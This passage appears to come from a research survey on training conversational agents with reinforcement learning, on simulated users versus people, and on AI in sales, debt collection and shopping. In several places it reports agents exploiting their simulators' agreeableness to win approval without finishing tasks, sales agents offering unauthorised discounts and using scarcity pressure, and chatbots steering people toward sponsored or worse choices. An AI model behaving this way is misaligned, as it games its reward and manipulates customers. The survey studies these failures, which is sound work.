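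Bao and colleagues later tested InfoPO on newer Qwen models and found smaller benefits. It beat GRPO by two to three points on ToolWOZ when parts of the customer's replies were missing, but did slightly worse when the replies were complete.

### Gains in customer service

The next table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that the MUA-RL models completed. Each cell lists the scores before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The training covered retail and airline tasks but not telecom.

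| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 → 31.4 → 49.8 | 12.5 → 16.0 → 19.0 | 19.1 → 9.0 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 → 53.7 → 66.0 | 14.8 → 24.0 → 38.0 | 29.9 → 23.5 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.2 → 58.2 → 67.3 | 23.5 → 31.1 → 45.4 | 24.8 → 19.3 → 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 70.2 | 53.0 | 38.9 |

The retail and airline gains are large, but the 165 training tasks match the original τ-bench in number and domain. Its successor has different tools and stricter rules but keeps the same two domains, so these scores partly reflect practice on similar tasks. The models also became more reliable during training, completing a steadily rising share of tasks in all eight attempts. Message length hardly changed, so longer messages don't explain the improvement.

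By October 2026, researchers were starting from much stronger small models. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) deals with groups of attempts that all fail. A copy of the model that can see the grading criteria looks for the first mistake likely to ruin the attempt. A second copy rewrites that step, and a third checks that the correction follows from what the agent could see and doesn't leak the answer. A filter removes corrections that the original model would be very unlikely to write.

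If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight failed attempts, this changes the advantages from zero for all eight to +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each remaining failure. The correction also shows where the attempt went wrong, and training can give extra weight to the tokens that changed the agent's direction.

| Model and training | Telecom | Retail | Airline |
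|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.8 | 45.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 36.8 | 67.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with corrections | 61.4 | 73.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 92.1 | 82.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO | 95.6 | 84.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with corrections | 96.5 | 88.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, no extra training | 97.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 |

In telecom tasks, the older model often tried to operate the customer's phone itself instead of telling the customer what to do. GRPO didn't raise its score on these tasks, while corrected attempts raised it by 25 points. Nearly all of this gain disappeared without the check for leaked answers.

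Switching to the newer model helped even more than the corrections did, at least in telecom. GRPO and corrections together added only four points to Qwen3.5-9B's telecom score, but more than 21 points in airline. An operator may therefore do better by trying a newer model before paying for training. The two tables aren't comparable, since Qwen3-8B's telecom score before training is 19.1 in one and 36.8 in the other.

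### New domains and new partners

MUA-RL's telecom results are a better test of transfer than its retail results. Imitation alone made all three models worse at telecom. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores above those of the original models, but by only 2.7 to 3.5 points, compared with 9 to 23 points in retail. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same on telecom without the imitation stage (28.1 percent) as with it (28.3 percent).

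Imitation was more useful for unfamiliar tools. On a separate test of multi-turn tool use, the same model scored 19.6 percent at the start, 26.0 after imitation and 28.4 after both stages. After reinforcement learning alone it scored 19.3, so practice with customers doesn't seem to have taught it general tool use without the examples it imitated.

Social skills learned with SocialRL transferred to new scenes, though the gains varied by model. On AgentSense, a set of situations taken from film and television scripts, SocialRL raised goal achievement from 46.3 to 68.1 percent for Gemma 3 4B and from 73.3 to 80.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 86.0 percent, gained only 1.2 points.

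A model's average score can rise even as its score with a particular partner falls. On Sotopia's hard scenes, SocialRL raised Qwen3-8B's average goal score from 6.68 to 7.07 out of 10, but its score with GPT-5.5 as the partner fell from 6.58 to 5.94. Gemma's average rose from 5.82 to 6.67, while its score with GPT-5.5 fell from 7.05 to 6.22. These small models may have learned tactics that work on weaker partners but fail on a stronger one.

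Changing the simulated user had no such effect on InfoPO. Its ColBench score rose from 0.480 to 0.502 when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the user, and its τ²-bench score rose from 0.173 to 0.215. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the competing methods, so the results don't show whether InfoPO keeps its lead over them.

The largest model is not necessarily the best training partner. Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

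A simulated user trained to behave like a person may prepare an agent for a wider range of users. Phan and colleagues trained agents in eight environments, with the user played by either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator, which had learned from human conversations. Agents trained with the specialised simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine unseen simulated users, though real people could differ from all nine.

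### Balancing the goal and the relationship

An agent that pushes for its goal can damage its relationship with the counterpart, so Wang and colleagues tested SocialRL with parts of its reward removed. For the relationship score, a judge model rates how much the counterpart's opinion of the agent changed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B talking to GPT-5.5.

| Reward used in training | Goal achieved | Relationship |
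|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Complete reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Final outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategy | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without sensitivity to the other person | 61.8% | 0.401 |

Without the reward for sensitivity, the agent achieved its goal almost as often as with the complete reward, but its relationships were worse than before training. An operator who tracked only completed goals would see a gain of more than nine points and miss the decline in its relationships.

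Removing the reward for advancing the goal lowered both the agent's goal score and its relationship score, though the relationship score stayed above the untrained model's. In the two-stage system of Wang and colleagues, the same change lowered the goal score on hard scenes from 7.63 to 7.21 and left the relationship score almost unchanged, at 3.39 compared with 3.40.

One SocialRL scenario shows how the two aims can be met together. The agent plays Ethan, who has to get his friend Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game without offending him. The untrained model told Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin then proposed a one-minute limit. The trained model waited until Benjamin joked that someone should call a timer, then suggested setting one and agreed to his offer of ninety seconds. The judge gave both conversations the same relationship score, +0.6, but gave the trained agent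 1 for its goal and the untrained one 0, because in the untrained agent's conversation the time limit was Benjamin's idea.

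## How far simulated users can be trusted

Simulated customers cost much less than paid participants over the thousands of conversations that training and testing require. They also make tests easier to repeat, because people behave differently each time. But an agent learns whatever works on the simulated customers it trains with, which helps an operator only if it also works on people.

### Building a simulated user

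Older simulators followed hand-written rules or statistics from recorded dialogues. Today's simulator is usually a general language model with a prompt that tells it to play the user. The prompt and the software around it supply four things:

1. An assigned goal, such as returning an air purifier. For Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a language model summarised what the user wanted in each of many real chats. The simulator received this summary, but the assistant did not.
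2. A persona. This can be a full profile with age, job and home town, or a single instruction to be impatient and expect fast answers.
3. Rules for revealing information. τ-bench tells its simulated customer to give details gradually and not to invent any.
4. A stopping signal. The simulator writes a special marker when it has finished, and the software ends the conversation. Many set-ups also limit the number of turns.

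In τ-bench, the simulator sends the marker that ends the conversation only once the customer has what the instruction asked for. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that such a customer can't stop wanting the goal, because the instruction specifies that she wants it. This matters little for a refund, which she presumably wants throughout, but it matters more for a sale, where the agent is trying to influence whether she wants to buy.

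### People in the customer's place

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and kept the agent the same. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups covered the same tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They then ran 31 simulators on these tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

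The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest ones. The table shows how one of these models, GPT-4o, differed from the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
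| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the human user gave just a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote complete, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. When an agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

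The simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1's scores for the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by 55 percent of the rating scale.

A simulator can sound unlike people and still give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds. Both studies measured this with an expected calibration error. They grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group:

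ECE = Σ_b w_b · |success with simulator in group b − success with people in group b|

Here w_b is the group's share of the tasks or conversations. If the rates differ by 20 points on half the tasks and agree on the rest, the error is 10 points. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their groups of people with one another, the error was 8.1 points. It was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, despite that model's unusual politeness, and 17.2 points for the newer GPT-5.1.

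Making a simulator sound more human can worsen its calibration. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

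### Which agents and customers the simulator misjudges

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had run every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

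With American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 percent on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Simulation therefore understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on some moderately difficult ones.

Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the same five runs both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all five runs 59 percent of the time. Chance explains the second gap less well. The agent averaged 68 percent with the simulator over all retail tasks, so if the 60 percent score was partly bad luck, it should have risen with new customers.

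The simulator also represented some groups better than others. In the United States, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
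| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, and the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. A company that tests its agent only in simulation could still miss that the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

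Changing the simulator can also change an agent's score. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0 percent of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer comparing two agents therefore has to test both with the same simulator.

Neither study had real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the human failures and 40 percent of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors may come from role-playing, since a participant can misread an instruction about which lamp to return, while a real customer knows which lamp she bought. The studies may therefore exaggerate how much harder people are to serve than simulators. They also can't show whether a simulator loses interest when a real customer would, because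 the participants, like the simulator, had been told what to want.

### Customers who decide not to buy

Chen studied 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers with their own money at stake. The customers were using a Chinese matchmaking service, and most were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. 793 conversations resulted in a verified payment. Chen cut these off at the first payment so that later messages about the service couldn't reveal the outcome.

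Chen calls the property under test decision fidelity, which means that a simulated population moves toward or away from a decision as real people do. A simulator could copy customers' spelling and brevity perfectly without having this property.

If a simulator holds a whole conversation by itself, the conversation soon differs from the real one, and the two customers are no longer responding to the same thing. Chen avoided this by giving both the same history:

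1. Choose points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through the customer's messages.
2. At each point, give the simulator the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and have it write her next message.
3. Have a language model classify both that message and the real one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
4. Subtract the real score from the simulated one. This is the depth bias.

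For example, one customer wrote that she was busy, which scores 0. The simulator asked how much the service cost, which scores 3, so the depth bias was +3. Chen averaged this bias within each conversation and then compared customers who eventually paid with those who didn't.

In 374 conversations with Claude as the simulator, the average bias was +0.09 for eventual buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of the sampled messages, and simulated ones in 13.5 percent. In simulation, the share considering a purchase rose from 21.9 to 40.1 percent, while the share deciding to buy stayed at 4.3 percent. The simulator therefore often turned refusal into interest, which Chen calls the disengagement deficit.

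The small bias for buyers understates the simulator's error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. The simulator overstated buyers' interest by 0.20 and 0.28 at the first two points and understated it by 0.20 at the last. For non-buyers, the bias grew from 0.25 to 0.50 over the conversation. The simulated interest stayed fairly high while real customers moved toward either buying or declining.

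Simulated customers exaggerated their interest most after a sales pitch, when 75 percent were considering a purchase, compared with 45 percent of real customers. After a neutral question, the figures were 5 and 4 percent. When the agent pressed for a sale, 10.7 percent of simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9 percent of real ones.

### Why permission to lose interest did not close the gap

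An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator not to feign interest out of politeness. Chen did this in a revised prompt, adding that real parents may be cold, impatient or evasive.

| Simulator | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, allowed to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

The new prompt nearly removed the average bias, which fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but left the difference between buyers and non-buyers almost unchanged. The simulator had become more reluctant when playing any customer, including those who went on to pay. Chen concludes that it had learned to act uninterested but not which customers should be, and attributes this to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaged. On this view, prompting can't supply the missing behaviour, and a simulator must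 learn it from real customers who left.

The difference between the groups is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the simulator has no information about who will buy. Suppose that, after the same history, half of customers say they are busy and never buy, and the other half ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator given only the history would produce each answer half the time, for an average score of 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, even though it matched the population exactly.

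Some of Chen's difference must therefore come from information that isn't in the history. The pattern over time fits this explanation, since the difference was only 0.05 at the first point and 0.71 at the last, where a customer's actual message probably reveals most about her decision. To find out how much of the gap a better simulator could close, researchers could ask experienced salespeople to read the same histories and predict who would buy.

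This objection doesn't weaken the evidence that ordinary simulated customers are too interested, because neither the average bias nor the responses to a pitch depend on knowing the outcome. A perfect simulator's average bias would be close to zero, and the ordinary prompt's was +0.24. Allowing simulated customers to lose interest may have corrected more of this excess interest than Chen suggests, but Chen didn't report how the revised simulator responded to a pitch.

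The method also can't test whether simulated customers leave, because each comparison needs a real message and so excludes the moment when a customer stops replying. Language models made all the classifications, which weren't checked against human labels, although classifying with DeepSeek instead of Claude gave a similar difference.

The evidence that this failure occurs with real money at stake comes from one matchmaking service in one country, so its size elsewhere is unknown. Parents acting for their children may refuse indirectly out of politeness, and a simulator could misread such refusals more often than a blunt "no". The τ-bench comparisons suggest that simulated users are too cooperative in general, but nobody has repeated Chen's comparison of buyers and non-buyers in another market.

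### A tactic that pays only in simulation

Suppose a sales agent can either pitch at once or first ask what worries the customer. Take Chen's figures for how many customers consider buying after a pitch, and assume that 40 percent of those customers buy and nobody else does. Assume also that asking first leads to a sale 24 percent of the time with both real and simulated customers. (The 40 and 24 percent are invented.)

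| Tactic | Sales to simulated customers | Sales to real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch at once | 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% | 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% |
| Ask first | 24% | 24% |

An agent that pitches and asks equally often in training sells to 27 percent of simulated customers on average. Pitching succeeds with 30 percent of them and asking with 24 percent, so reinforcement learning makes pitching more common. With real customers, the average would be 21 percent, and asking would do better than pitching.

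After training, the agent pitches to everyone, with a predicted 300 sales per 1,000 customers. It actually makes 180, while asking first would have made 240. A million more simulated calls wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the simulator would keep rewarding the pitch. Training would lead to the same mistake with any alternative that sells to between 18 and 30 percent of customers.

Chen didn't train an agent or measure how many sales a pitch gains or loses, so the real size of this effect is unknown. Some evidence shows that agents do exploit their simulators. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulator whose replies hardly varied earned higher rewards sooner than one trained with a more varied simulator, but its performance later deteriorated while the other agent's held up. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can also exploit a simulator's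 tendency to agree, learning to win approval without completing the task.

### Simulators trained on what people wrote

One fix is to fine-tune the simulator on the human side of real conversations. Suh and colleagues tested whether this produces a better assistant. They trained copies of the same small Qwen model with different simulators, keeping the judges, scoring criteria and training method the same. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

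The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 percent against the one trained with the role-playing model.

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had learned a good deal, but mainly how to work with that simulator. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, while the other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5. On a separate benchmark of real requests, adding personas to the role-playing simulator produced a better assistant. Using a larger model helped when the simulator was fine-tuned, but brought no significant gain when it was role-playing.

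CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, and its human testers were more satisfied, so role-play doesn't always fail. The benefits of fine-tuning may also depend on the task. On the benchmark, Suh and colleagues found the largest gains in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. They didn't test sales or other conversations in which the user may resist.

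Fine-tuned simulators can drift from their assigned goals. In tests by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people, probably because these simulators followed their instructions poorly. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also found that most fine-tuned simulators covered less of the task, though they sounded more natural. The paper's own model, UserLM-2.0, did best on both measures, but real conversations still led by 28.2 percent on naturalness and 8.0 percent on coverage. UserLM-2.0 cost 11 cents per 100 usable conversations, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

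Fine-tuning has made simulated search users more realistic in what they find as well as in their style. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates users of a conversational search system. When real users found nothing relevant, a prompted simulator still found a relevant passage 57 percent of the time. Only the fine-tuned version avoided this bias, and a human reader couldn't tell its dialogues from real ones.

Simulated users can't be trusted just because they pass for human. In a small blind test, *PersonaForge* (2026) found that annotators judged 72 percent of its simulated conversations to be real, compared with 75 percent of the real ones. The test didn't show whether the simulated users accepted or rejected the same things as people.

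### Matching outcomes as well as style

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on difficult behaviour as well as human wording. They drew 13 patterns from 2,155 conversations in which people had explained their own messages and reactions. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements late and abandoning an unresolved request. Training rewarded the simulator for showing an assigned pattern at a plausible moment, and a third of the examples had no assigned pattern.

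On τ-bench, MIMESIS had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But this comparison may be unfair. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with people 63.6 percent of the time, exactly the rate Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, it is probably too low for the newer agent, and a simulator that matches it would be harder to serve than real people.

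In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared simulated outcomes with those of 483 of the human conversations from the larger τ-bench study. Their system, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into instructions that any language model can use to simulate how that user behaves. CUE reproduced success rates and types of failure better than other persona methods. Some methods that sounded more human matched the human outcomes less well.

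In one of its two modes, CUE reads the finished conversation it is about to replay. The researchers tried to remove information about the outcome but can't guarantee that none remains. The second mode generates new users without access to the target conversation, so it better tests whether the method would work where no human data exist. The researchers used behaviour and style for training and success rates only for evaluation.

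None of these studies trained a simulator directly on who paid and who left. Chen suggests either using the non-buyers' conversations for this or adding a separate model of willingness to determine when the simulated customer stops cooperating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a related measure of whether a simulator criticises the assistant at the same points as real users do.

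### Using several simulators and checking them

Training with several simulators makes it harder for an agent to exploit the habits of one. LOGIGEN's evidence for this comes from making a single model's replies more random, and the paper leaves mixing different models to future work. Mixing models also can't remove an error they all share. Claude and DeepSeek overstated non-buyers' interest by almost the same amount, so an agent trained with both would still practice on simulated non-buyers who seem too interested.

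Developers also need to know whether their checks can detect a bad simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user who works with an agent on projects such as web apps and games. The faults included changing the user's goal, stopping too early and approving broken work. They applied four existing sets of measures, adapted to these tasks. The best two detected six of the ten faults, and the measures from the larger τ-bench study detected none. All four missed a simulator that favoured one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' rankings. Some combined scores were higher for simulators that accepted broken work.

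The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but they had also chosen the faults themselves. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, one ranked agents most accurately, while another stayed closest to the users' behaviour and goals. A developer may therefore need one simulator for choosing between agents and another for training them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is practical for refunds and rebookings, where a paid participant can take on the customer's goal. For sales, participants would have to be free to keep their money instead of buying.

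## Selling to real customers: benchmarks and field trials

Unlike a customer asking for a refund, who wants the conversation to succeed, a customer on a sales call may only want it to end. The seller has to find out what she needs, answer her objections, and propose a next step such as a booking or payment, which she is free to refuse. The seller also has to know when to give up. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a study of 11,627 sales calls, more than 94 percent of which failed. The researchers built a program that follows the transcript during a call and decides whether to quit. They estimate it could raise expected sales by over 30 percent, because salespeople tend to stay too long on calls that are unlikely to end in a sale.

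### A benchmark with reluctant customers

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests selling with SalesLLM, a set of 1,805 scenarios (1,000 in Chinese and 805 in English) in which a model tries to sell consumer goods or financial services to a simulated customer. Each customer has an age, a job, a home city, and reasons for and against buying. Each also has one of five difficulty levels, which set how inclined the customer is to buy and how cooperatively they behave.

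The score is the average of two parts, each out of 10:

Score = 0.5 · (buying intent) + 0.5 · (selling performance)

A small classifier trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations rates the customer's buying intent at one of five levels, from insulting (2 points) to clearly intending to buy (10 points). A judge model scores selling performance by checking for a stated commitment to buy, an agreed next step, useful information about the customer, and objections that the seller has resolved. It gives credit only if the customer's messages show the progress, so an agent can't raise its score just by claiming to have resolved an objection. The combined score had an average correlation of 0.86 with human ratings of 2,000 conversations.

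Across six models, the average score fell steadily from 6.79 with easy customers to 4.98 with adversarial ones. An agent could score 5 without selling anything, because a customer with no intention of buying still earns it 6 points for buying intent.

Su and colleagues had salespeople with at least a year of experience sell in Chinese to a customer played by GPT-4o. The salespeople scored 6.33, and five of the 15 models scored higher, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 at 6.74. Su and colleagues conclude that the best models match junior to intermediate salespeople but not experts, though they didn't test any experts.

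In a separate comparison with real customer messages, GPT-4o played the customer but mistakenly took on the salesperson's role in 17.4 percent of its turns, for instance by pitching the product. Su and colleagues therefore built their own user simulator, CustomerLM. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers, then trained it with DPO on 268 pairs of faulty and corrected replies. CustomerLM made the same mistake in 8.8 percent of its turns.

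Changing the simulated customer changed which models looked best:

| Seller | Chinese, GPT-4o customer | Chinese, CustomerLM | English, GPT-4o customer | English, CustomerLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.74 | 7.03 | 6.10 | 5.80 |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.01 | 7.14 | 5.92 | 5.55 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 6.50 | 6.89 | 6.31 | 5.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.52 | 5.93 | 6.39 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.22 | 5.92 | 5.90 | 5.84 |

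Across all 15 models, scores with the two customers correlated at 0.57 in Chinese but only 0.24 in English. Some of the disagreement in English may be chance, because the models' scores with each customer fell within one point of each other and came from a single run. Differences that small are also a poor basis for choosing a sales agent.

The two simulated customers also react differently to pressure. In one test, the seller could approach a customer again after she declined. Doubao's English score with CustomerLM fell by 0.34 on average after these follow-ups. In one conversation, a customer politely asked for time to think. The agent responded with a limited-time discount, claims about other buyers and a warning about scarcity, and she then refused outright. As the customer, GPT-4o tends to put up with such pressure politely, much like the overly interested customers behind Chen's disengagement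 deficit.

Agents also sometimes offered discounts that their instructions didn't allow. These offers can raise the score, but a real business would have to honour them or disappoint the customer.

*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests small models as they try to sell Samsung phones to 12 kinds of resistant buyer, including a loyal Apple user and a customer worried about privacy. It covers 13,680 simulated conversations under varying sales conditions. Agents made a sale 16.1 percent of the time with a limit of five turns, 44.4 percent with ten and 42.6 percent with twenty. A phrase such as "okay send the link" counts as a purchase, so these rates measure agreement rather than payment.

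### Collecting debts by telephone

Debt collectors, like salespeople, have to persuade reluctant people to pay, so debt collection is a test of persuasion with real money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses both people and AI to call borrowers who have missed a payment.

The AI callers, which the lender had introduced in 2018, had little in common with today's language models. They followed a four-stage script. After telling the borrower about the debt, the software sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay within two hours, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already. It then gave a suitable scripted answer in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic.

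Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers in two ways. The first was a regression discontinuity design based on a company rule. AI callers permanently handled nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers who owe 295 yuan should differ little from those who owe 305, so a sudden change in repayment at the 300-yuan line shows the effect of using human rather than AI callers.

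Thirty days after the due date, the share of the overdue amount that AI callers had collected was 9 percentage points lower than the share human callers had collected. A year after the due date, the gap was still about 5 points. AI callers also handled most of the debts just above the cutoff for the first few days, so this comparison mainly shows what happened after people took over.

The second comparison was a randomized experiment. Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of larger debts, and Choi and colleagues analysed those whose borrowers were late for the second time. Half of these borrowers got calls from AI on days 2 to 5 and from people afterwards, while the other half got calls only from people. By day 5, the group that started with AI had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it was still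 0.7 points after a year, or about 1 percent of what the group called only by people had repaid.

Four days of AI calls also seemed to affect later payments. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does such lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person also repaid less at first, but they caught up within days. This suggests that the lasting damage was specific to AI calls. However, even inexperienced people collected far more than the AI callers, so an equally ineffective human caller might have done the same harm.

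Part of the difference came from promises. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller. Those who did promise the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a person, even though human callers also accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only same-day promises. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, but the figures don't prove this because the borrowers who promised may have differed between the two groups.

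Human callers also had the advantage of calling 29 percent more often on the first day and, for part of the period, contacting borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often. Neither difference explains most of the gap. After the company stopped human and AI callers from contacting relatives and colleagues during the first days, the AI callers still collected 9.4 points less by day 4.

Language models can hold a much freer conversation about a debt, but the evidence on their performance comes from tests without real debts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* that the models tend to concede more than human negotiators. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduces a benchmark with varied simulated debtors, on which most existing models succeeded less than 75 percent of the time.

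### Answering shoppers' questions

AI did much better at helping people who were already thinking of buying. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven experiments at a large international online retailer, including one with a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. In September and October 2023, 44,614 customers asked for help with products that the retailer sold itself. A randomly chosen two thirds got the chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual automatic reply to such questions, which said that customer service was unavailable.

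Sales per customer were 16.3 percent higher with the chatbot, though the standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 5 to 28 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from more people buying, as the share who made a purchase rose from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent. The amount each buyer spent didn't change detectably. Returns didn't increase and customers' ratings were slightly better, so there is no sign that the chatbot talked people into purchases they regretted.

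The automatic message may have annoyed customers and made the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons, and the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. When it could also pass difficult conversations to a person, sales were 25 percent higher than with no service and 11.5 percent higher than with human staff alone, though the 11.5 percent difference was only weakly significant.

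The retailer didn't share the conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot helped by informing customers or by persuading them. One of the researchers was also an employee of the company, and two were consultants to it.

*An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a smaller effect from a randomized trial on a platform where sellers present products in live video. Access to an AI assistant raised sales by 3 percent and reduced the return rate by 12.55 percent. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that many viewers with access had no question to ask, whereas everyone in the retailer's experiment had already asked for help.

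### Disclosure and independent experiments

Customers may react differently if they know they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested this on more than 6,200 customers, who received highly structured sales calls offering a loan renewal. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the bots were much simpler than current agents and people have since grown used to talking to AI.

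Academic experiments from 2026 show that newer models can strongly influence choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an agent based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. When the agent tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, nearly three times as many did so as with the search engine.

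In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. People with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed participants, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

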